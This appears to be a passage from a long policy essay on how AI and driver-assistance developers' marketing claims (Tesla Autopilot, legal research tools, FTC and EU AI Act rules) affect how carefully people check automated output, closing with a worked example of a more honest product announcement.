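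According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, the main design arguments were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and did too little to keep them attentive. The victims' lawyers also criticised the name "Autopilot".

Jurors did hear some of Musk's general remarks about Autopilot, which the judge allowed because they could help show what an ordinary consumer would expect of the car. According to Tesla's (2025) motion to overturn the verdict, she later ruled that the remarks could not support punitive damages because McGee had never heard them. The jury could therefore decide that the car fell short of what ordinary buyers expected without deciding that any advertisement had influenced McGee.

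The evidence about ordinary buyers was also thin. Cummings acknowledged that she had no scientific study showing that the word "Autopilot" confused users. A survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany had found that 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. But the survey's question would not detect a belief like that of McGee, who knew that the car couldn't drive itself and still overestimated what it would do in an emergency.

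Tesla blamed McGee alone. It pointed out that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It also argued that any safety feature "may embolden a few reckless drivers" while making many others safer.

A driver could become careless because the car steers well, whatever its maker calls it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, concluded that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to overestimate the system. It also concluded that the system encouraged confidence by doing so much of the driving while doing too little to check that the driver was paying attention. We can't separate the effect of the name from that of the design using McGee's testimony.

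Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reports. Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending. A reversal might be based on Florida's rules about product defects or damages, and would not necessarily cast doubt on what McGee said he believed.

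### Drivers who never testified

A California lawsuit linked advertising to a driver's behaviour much more directly. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck on a freeway. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026), the suit alleged that because of Tesla's advertising he thought the car "would drive itself and he no longer needed to drive it". Data from the car showed that Autopilot had been on about 12 minutes before the crash. Tesla replied that he had ignored warnings in the manual and the car.

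In *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc.* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed a claim that Tesla had concealed information but let the misrepresentation claims continue. He called the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading" and ruled that the suit could rely on Musk's statement that the system was "probably better" than a human driver. At that stage, a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms, so no jury decided whether the advertising had misled Mendoza.

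Nobody could ask Mendoza what he had believed, either. Marquette Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that the Florida case was unusual because the victim was a bystander. In most states, a surviving driver would collect nothing if a jury found him 67% responsible, so he has good reason not to sue. Courts therefore rarely hear from the drivers who could best describe how a developer's claims affected them.

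Tesla's record in court is a poor guide to how often its claims mislead drivers. By July 2025, it had won two jury trials and settled at least four lawsuits over deadly Autopilot crashes, according to AP News. In the first trial over a death, in 2023, Tesla argued that the driver had been drinking and that there was no evidence Autopilot was on, Fortune (2023) reports. A company can also settle the cases it is most likely to lose, so that juries hear the ones where the plaintiffs' case is weaker.

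Another case helps show that Tesla's claims reach buyers. In *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, Tushnet (2025) describes a ruling that let some owners sue as a group over the company's statements about self-driving. Tesla has no independent dealers, so the court reasoned that people considering an expensive driving package would very probably visit its website, where the Autopilot page was the main source of detail. The case did not address how buyers later supervised their cars.

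### California's ruling on Tesla's names

In December 2025, after a five-day hearing before an administrative judge, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and violated state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). From May 2021, Tesla's website had used both names and described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", although none of the cars could operate that way.

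The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The California DMV put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026, the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced that Tesla had stopped using the term "Autopilot" to market its cars in California and would avoid the suspension.

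This is a stronger finding about a false claim than anything in the Florida case, because the department ruled directly on the names. It is weaker evidence about supervision, because in its announcements the department says that misleading advertising endangers lives but doesn't report how any driver behaved.

Researchers could use the change to test whether the name made drivers careless. Tesla's cars record strikeouts, so researchers could compare strikeouts among people who bought cars in California before and after February 2026, then make the same comparison in a state where the marketing did not change. If the name had made drivers careless, strikeouts among new owners should have fallen more in California than in the other state. A small difference would be hard to interpret, however, because people would still know the old name from news reports and friends.

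### Legal research tools and their promises

Makers of legal research tools had promised that their products would avoid hallucinations, but the tools did not live up to the broadest of these promises when Magesh and colleagues tested them. Hallucination rates ranged from 17% for Lexis+ AI to 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. GPT-4, a general model with no legal database, hallucinated on 43% of the same questions.

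Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, replied that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of question its customers ask. Magesh and colleagues had included deliberately difficult questions, including some with a false premise. Both figures could be right for the questions tested, and a lawyer would need to know which set was more like their own work.

Later products may do better. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published results for three legal research tools and ChatGPT on about 200 questions. All four scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers. Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis took part, so the results don't show whether the products that Magesh and colleagues tested have improved.

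Vendors' wording has become less absolute in some places. Thomson Reuters's newer phrase for CoCounsel, "trusted work product", is much harder to test than Casetext's earlier promise that the product would not make up facts.

### What sanctioned lawyers said they believed

Judges who find invented citations often order the lawyer to explain them, so court records contain many statements about why someone failed to check. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI hallucinations. It passed 500 entries in late 2025 and has kept growing. Many entries involve people without lawyers. The database can't be used to estimate how often AI errors reach courts, because it leaves out errors nobody noticed and filings that were correct.

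In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known case, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and it gave him precedents that did not exist. He testified that he had not realised it could make up cases and had taken it for "a super search engine". When he became concerned about one of the precedents, he asked ChatGPT whether it was real and accepted its assurance that it was.

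Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, gave a similar explanation in a sworn statement the same year. He had given his own lawyer false citations from Google Bard, which he had understood to be a "super-charged search engine".

Both men fundamentally misunderstood what the product did. Someone who believes a tool only finds documents has no apparent reason to check that its citations exist. A developer's description could create or correct that belief, but neither man blamed a specific promise by OpenAI or Google. Both also had reason to describe the mistake as innocent, because judges usually punish lawyers more severely for knowingly submitting false citations.

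Ignorance of the risk can't explain every case. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama lawyer at a large firm added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them, although he knew his firm restricted the use of AI. The judge removed him and two colleagues from the case. Because he already knew the risk, a more cautious product description would probably have made little difference.

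Some of these cases also involve specialist legal tools. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer prepared an outline with CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, then sent it to colleagues at another firm, who turned it into a brief. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist. The order does not establish which tool produced the errors. The colleagues did not know that AI had been involved, so claims about those tools could not have affected how carefully they checked.

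In *Gauthier v. Goodyear* (2024), a Texas lawyer came closer than any of these other lawyers to relying on a legal vendor. He had drafted a filing with Anthropic's Claude. He told the court that he had then checked it with an AI feature from LexisNexis, and that the feature had not flagged the false citations. He may have trusted the feature instead of opening the cases, which would have revealed the problem. But he did not attribute that trust to LexisNexis's advertising.

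Neither these lawyers nor Howe, in the Kentucky appeal, told the court that a vendor's promise was why they had not checked. This is only weak evidence that such promises have no effect. Judges ask whether a lawyer verified the citations, because lawyers must do so whatever a vendor promised. Blaming an advertisement would be a poor defence and could sound like an admission of carelessness. McGee's lawyers and the victims' lawyers had reasons to explore his trust in Autopilot, but nobody in a sanctions hearing has much reason to investigate what a lawyer had read about a product.

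### Accuracy figures that regulators challenged

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI product that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, the kind of number that should most affect how carefully people check its output. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found that its figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals.

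If a check costs $8 and catches 80% of errors, it is worth doing at an error rate of one in 100,000 only if each missed error would cost at least $1 million. At one in 1,000, the threshold falls to $10,000. A hospital that believed the advertised figure could therefore have had good reason to skip reviews that were in fact worthwhile.

The attorney general did not announce a corrected rate, or report that any hospital had reduced its checking or that any patient had been harmed. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises, and to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

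The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has brought several similar cases:

| Company and product | Claim | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, legal services | "The world's first robot lawyer" | The company had not tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text | 98% accurate | Independent tests found 53% accuracy on general text |
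| IntelliVision, facial recognition | Among the most accurate on the market, with no racial or gender bias | The company lacked the evidence to support this |
| Evolv, security scanners | Detects weapons while ignoring harmless items | The scanners missed some weapons and raised alarms over harmless items |

All four companies settled in 2024 or 2025, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. The orders restrict what the companies can claim, and DoNotPay also agreed to pay $193,000.

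The overclaim is clearest in Workado's case because the two percentages can be compared directly. A teacher who believed the 98% figure might accuse a student of cheating without looking for other evidence. The FTC only had to allege that the claim was misleading or unsupported and would matter to customers, so it did not need to find a teacher who had done this.

The Evolv case came closest to showing a failure of oversight. The FTC said that in 2022 a student carried a seven-inch knife past a school's scanners and stabbed another student with it. A school that expects a scanner to catch weapons might search fewer bags by hand. To show that Evolv's claims had this effect, the FTC would have needed records of searches before and after the school installed the scanners, and evidence that staff would have searched more if they had known the real detection rate.

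## What developers owe the people who check

OpenAI tells people in its terms of use to evaluate output before they rely on it, and Thomson Reuters sells CoCounsel with "human oversight by design". Developers who count on people to catch a system's mistakes are treating human review as a safeguard, like a filter that blocks dangerous requests. If an advertisement makes people review less carefully, it weakens that safeguard, just as a fault in the filter would. On this argument, developers should take as much care over what they publish about a system as over the system itself.

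This duty would be stronger than ordinary honesty, because it would cover names, demonstrations and true statements that leave a false impression. It depends on four premises:

1. The developer relies on human review.
2. Human review catches enough errors to be worth protecting.
3. The developer's statements affect how well people review.
4. The developer can prevent the problem more easily than the reviewer can.

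Some developers rely on human review less than others. Anthropic has replaced most of Claude Code's permission requests with an automated check, so less now depends on users approving commands one by one. But users still have to judge the finished code.

Human review often catches little, as with the doctors who missed most of the errors in AI-drafted messages and the testers who let through most of Claude Code's dangerous commands. Some organisations may have no real review at all. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams that need to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Developers' claims can't do much to weaken a check that nobody carries out, but the developer is then citing a safeguard that doesn't work. The developer should find another safeguard, or at least tell customers how many errors reviewers miss.

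Whether developers' statements affect how well people review is the least certain part of the argument. Claims change what people believe, but nobody has shown that a real announcement makes human reviewers miss more errors. Still, a developer doesn't need proof before taking a cheap precaution. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers like the firm that loses $8,000 by believing a false error rate. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the vendor's wording will mislead 5% of them, the expected loss is $40,000, which would justify spending up to that amount on better wording.

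If 1,000 customers each spent $472 on spot checks to find out whether a system's error rate is below 5%, they would spend $472,000 in total to learn much the same thing. The developer, who usually knows the system better, could instead run one good test and publish the result. But only the customer knows the work well enough to tell whether an error would cost $200 or $2 million. This supports a duty for developers to publish error rates, but not to decide how much each customer should check.

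### Objections to a strong duty

Tesla argued in the Florida case that George McGee alone was to blame for the crash. Courts similarly hold lawyers responsible for the citations in briefs they sign, whatever a vendor has promised. A strong duty on developers could encourage carelessness, because people who can blame an advertisement have less reason to check.

But two parties can share responsibility, as the Florida jury decided. Professionals also need accurate information to do their duty. Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association's advice to US lawyers on generative AI, says that the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found it accurate need not read every contract when using it to summarise a large set. A lawyer who believes an inflated accuracy figure could check too little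 while trying to follow this advice.

US advertising law is based partly on the assumption that buyers discount boasts. In its 1983 policy statement on deception, the FTC said it generally would not pursue obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. There is some evidence that people discount claims, as participants in Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating study did with stated accuracy.

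A buyer has to know how much a seller exaggerates, though, to discount the claim correctly. Suppose two vendors both advertise 90% accuracy, and one tool is right 90% of the time and the other 80%. A buyer who takes 10 points off every advertised figure will be right about the exaggerator but trust the honest vendor too little. The honest vendor then has to exaggerate too or lose sales. Chris Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, said when the agency proposed its order against Workado that misleading claims about AI make it harder for legitimate providers to reach customers.

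Strict rules could also make developers too modest. *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, makes this case using advertisements about the health benefits of breakfast cereals, which set off a competition that taught the public about food. The potential benefit of the claims was enormous, and little harm would have followed if they had proved wrong. Excessive doubt about AI can also do harm. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, doctors with little trust in the AI rejected most of its correct diagnoses.

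A duty to be accurate would also forbid developers from understating what AI can do. The Heritage Foundation favours weighing the harm if a claim is false against the benefit if it is true, which can give a different answer for AI than for cereal. Someone who eats bran for no benefit loses very little, but a hospital that stops reviewing patient summaries could miss a dangerous mistake. In Lijo's worked example, underestimating the error rate wasted far more time than overestimating it. But excessive caution can be the worse mistake when errors do little harm and checks are slow.

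Finally, developers have to inform people who will never check an output. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that companies building AI have a duty to be honest about what is coming. He was warning about job losses, but the same duty applies to security. A government preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks needs to know the most a model can do with the best settings and many attempts. If OpenAI had hidden Astra's ExploitBench score to keep accountants careful, officials would have been less prepared.

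This is a good reason to publish impressive results, but not to publish them alone. A model that breaks into a browser once in 20 attempts is dangerous to the browser's users but almost useless to someone who needs it to work the first time. Developers should report a model's best performance together with its ordinary error rate because, as Dreyfuss and Raux found, people treat success on a hard task as evidence about an AI's overall performance.

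### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act already contains several of these duties. They fall mainly on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, rather than on deployers, the organisations that use them. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

*Article 13* requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state what the system is for, how accurate deployers can expect it to be, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change its accuracy. *Article 15* also requires the provider to declare which measures of accuracy it used. Neither article explicitly requires a separate error rate for each kind of task, but a provider that knows its system does much worse on one kind would probably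 have to disclose this as a circumstance that affects accuracy.

According to Recital 74, in the Act's preamble, providers should give this information "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements". Courts can use a recital to interpret the law, but it doesn't create a duty by itself.

*Article 14*, on human oversight, mentions automation bias by name. The provider must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, override it and "remain aware" that they may rely on it too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias, and that a legal requirement to be aware is hard to enforce. Vicente and Matute's results support the criticism, since most of their participants knew that the AI made mistakes but still followed some of its wrong suggestions.

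The same article is much more specific about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers who have reason to think that following the instructions creates a serious risk must stop using the system and report the problem. A mistake in the instructions can therefore affect every deployer that complies.

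Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, as reported in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of general-purpose models must inform companies that build on them | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Instructions, declared accuracy and human oversight for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
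| The same duties for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties will cover a listed system that was on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them.

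Providers also lack agreed ways to measure accuracy. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had finished only one of the official standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

A provider's marketing can affect whether its system counts as high-risk, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its promotional materials. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them.

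DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, puts more responsibility on the customer. It argues that the user of a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT decides what the tool is for, and may take on a provider's duties if that use is high-risk. Under the Commission's draft, a developer could not rely on this argument if its marketing invited that use. OpenAI's promise that Astra can do anything you can do on a computer is very broad, though a regulator would also consider OpenAI's usage policies. The draft isn't binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

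Many chatbots and coding agents will probably fall outside the high-risk category. *Article 53* covers the general-purpose models behind them. It requires developers to give a "good understanding" of a model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. The minimum list in *Annex XII* includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical formats, but no error rates or test results. The developer must record its evaluation results in a separate file, which regulators can request.

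A company building a legal research tool could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without knowing how often the model is wrong. Since July 2026, it has been able to complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A lawyer who only uses the finished tool can't use this channel.

### US advertising law and its limits

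US law has no comparable list of required facts, but it covers ordinary advertisements as well as instructions. An FTC policy statement (1984) explains that advertisers need evidence for objective claims before publishing them. An advertiser that refers to tests or studies must have at least as much evidence as the advertisement suggests. Otherwise it needs a "reasonable basis", and what counts as reasonable depends partly on the harm a false claim would do and the cost of gathering the evidence.

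According to FTC training material, advertisers are responsible for every reasonable interpretation of their claims, including what they only imply. If reasonable customers would take a true claim of "96% on a contracts test" to mean that a tool will get 96% of their own contracts right, the vendor needs evidence for that too. In a similar case, the FTC alleged that Workado advertised its detector for more general use after training it to work well only on academic writing.

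Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing, but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

Advertisers don't need evidence for puffery, meaning vague praise or exaggeration that reasonable buyers would not treat as fact. The boundary can be hard to find:

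| Claim | Likely treatment in the US |
|---|---|
| Workado's "98% accurate" | Objective, so it needs evidence |
| LexisNexis's "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" | Objective, but lawyers might disagree about what it promises |
| DoNotPay's "The world's first robot lawyer" | Could sound like puffery, but the FTC treated it as a claim about the quality of the product's work |
| OpenAI's "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" | Uncertain, because benchmark scores accompany it |
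| Thomson Reuters's "trusted work product" | Probably puffery |

Supporting facts can turn a boast into an objective claim. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a US appeals court ruled that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself, but became misleading when Papa John's used it alongside advertisements comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Papa John's still won because Pizza Hut had not shown that the misleading message affected what people bought.

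The legal distinction between factual claims and puffery is a poor guide to which claims affect reviewers. The name "AutonoDrive" is as vague as most puffery, yet drivers who learned about the car under that name were more confident in it.

A disclaimer can make a claim more precise, but it can't correct a false one. In its guidance on online advertising, the FTC tells companies to change a claim if the small print would have to contradict it. The FTC also warned in a 1983 statement that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because people may read only the headline. A notice that CoCounsel can make mistakes therefore could not correct a promise that the tool "does not make up facts", though it might qualify a promise to speed up legal research.

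A disclaimer that satisfies a court may still do little for oversight, as the trial of ChatGPT's notice on medical students suggests.

### What developers have promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily committed at the White House to publish reports on significant new models. The reports would cover each model's capabilities, its appropriate and inappropriate uses, and its limitations, including any major weaknesses that affect where people should use it. This is close to what reviewers need, but a company can keep the promise by publishing a long system card that few reviewers will read.

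Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, internal rules the company published in 2022, deals more directly with oversight. It requires product teams to design their systems and educational materials so that the people responsible for oversight remain aware of automation bias. Neither this standard nor the White House commitments require a company to find out whether a launch post makes people check AI output less well.

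Anthropic has published a more demanding standard for its model than for its marketing. In its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. If a company applied the same rule to its launch posts, it would have to correct understatement as well as exaggeration.

### Which duties would help reviewers

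Theory strongly supports publishing error rates by task, which let users check only the outputs most likely to be wrong. The experiments are less conclusive. In Cabrera and colleagues' tests, descriptions of where a system tended to fail helped people detect its errors, but participants in Vered and colleagues' study still followed wrong advice. People may also ignore the numbers, as they did in He and colleagues' loan experiment.

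Developers would have to test each kind of task separately. For each kind, a developer needs to grade about 380 outputs to estimate an error rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. If grading each output takes an expert an hour at $100, testing six kinds of task would cost about $230,000. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a small one might not be able to, so it would be reasonable to expect more from companies with more customers or more dangerous products.

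The most useful rates would count harmful errors that leave no visible sign separately from cases where an agent stops and asks for help.

Singer and Jenness's experiment supports making limits as prominent as strengths, because a difference in emphasis affected what drivers thought the car could do. It's less clear that balanced material would improve oversight. Stressing limits may make people doubt a system's strengths too. It may even make them trust the system more, as happened when people read about a weakness in Ventura and colleagues' AI. A prominent limitation may help most when people can tell from it which outputs to check.

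Developers have good reason to tell users what to verify, since different errors need different checks. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who opened other websites were no more accurate, so the advice to "check important information" may be too vague to help. A legal research company could instead tell lawyers to open each case to check the quotations, and to search separately for precedents the tool missed.

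Experimental support for this duty is mostly indirect. Bo and colleagues reminded people to verify, with mixed results. Irons and colleagues showed people the relevant paragraphs, which made checking faster but not more accurate. Nobody seems to have tested whether a developer's list of recommended checks makes people miss fewer errors.

**Correction after release** matters because people who believe a false claim may stop checking and never discover the error. It also matters when an update makes a system worse at a particular job. A note in a change log is unlikely to reach people who remember the original announcement. The FTC order against Workado sets a useful precedent by requiring the company to email eligible customers about the case. But the person who receives the email may have bought the tool for others to use, so developers should also display corrections in the product.

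No experiment appears to have tested corrections of AI accuracy claims. The closest evidence comes from Barg-Walkow and Rogers's study, in which experience with a system corrected inflated figures but not figures that were too low. Understatements may therefore be harder to correct.

**Testing announcements on users** would show whether any of this works. Drug companies in the US already test whether ordinary people understand a medicine's label before selling the medicine without a prescription. Testing understanding isn't enough, though, because many drivers in Singer and Jenness's study overestimated the car even though they understood their role. An AI company would need to count how many errors people miss after reading the announcement.

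For example, a company could show some reviewers its planned announcement and others a plain, accurate description, then give everyone an output with one planted error. If 20% of reviewers normally miss the error, the company would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. This would cost little compared with most product launches. Nobody has shown that companies that test their announcements end up with more careful users. The case for testing therefore rests on reasoning, but unlike the other duties, this one would produce the missing evidence.

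### An example of a better claim

Suppose a company sells LeaseReader, an invented AI tool that summarises commercial leases. Its launch post might begin:

> Meet LeaseReader 4, the AI colleague that reads leases like a senior partner. With 96% accuracy, it lets your team stop reading and start deciding.

The 96% figure could be true. Suppose the company checked three items in each of 1,000 lease summaries written by LeaseReader. Names or dates were wrong in 2 summaries, payment terms were wrong in 21, and 84 left out a right to end the lease early. That makes 107 errors in 3,000 items, so 96.4% were correct.

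A version that met the duties above might read:

> LeaseReader 4 summarises a commercial lease in about a minute. It is very reliable on names and dates, but it misses a right to end the lease early in about one lease in 12. We tested it on 1,000 signed leases in English that two lawyers had already read. It got a name or date wrong in 2 leases, got a payment term wrong in 21, and left out a right to end the lease early in 84. We recommend always reading the termination clauses yourself, because our links to the lease can't show you what the summary left out. We also recommend checking the payment terms if a mistake would be expensive. We haven't tested handwritten changes or leases in other languages. If we find that these figures are wrong, or an update makes them worse, we will email every customer and show a notice in LeaseReader.

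The new version still advertises the tool's speed and its best results, and it tells customers which check they can usually skip. A firm might pay $8 for each check, which catches 80% of errors, and lose $200 for each error it misses. If the firm applied the original 96.4% figure to every part of the summary, it would expect each check to save about $5.70, less than the $8 cost, so it would check nothing. With the separate rates, it can calculate that checking the termination clauses saves $13.44 per lease, or $5,440 over 1,000 leases after paying for the checks.

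The same firm would be right not to check payment terms, because each check would save only $3.36. A firm for which a mistake in those terms costs $5,000 would save $84 per check. LeaseReader's maker can't know which kind of firm is reading its announcement, but both kinds can use the announcement to make the right decision.

These calculations assume that customers use the figures as intended. Some customers might instead take the precise figures as a sign that the company is honest, and so trust its tool completely. The company could test this by giving one group of lawyers the original announcement and another the new one, then counting how many missing termination rights each group finds.
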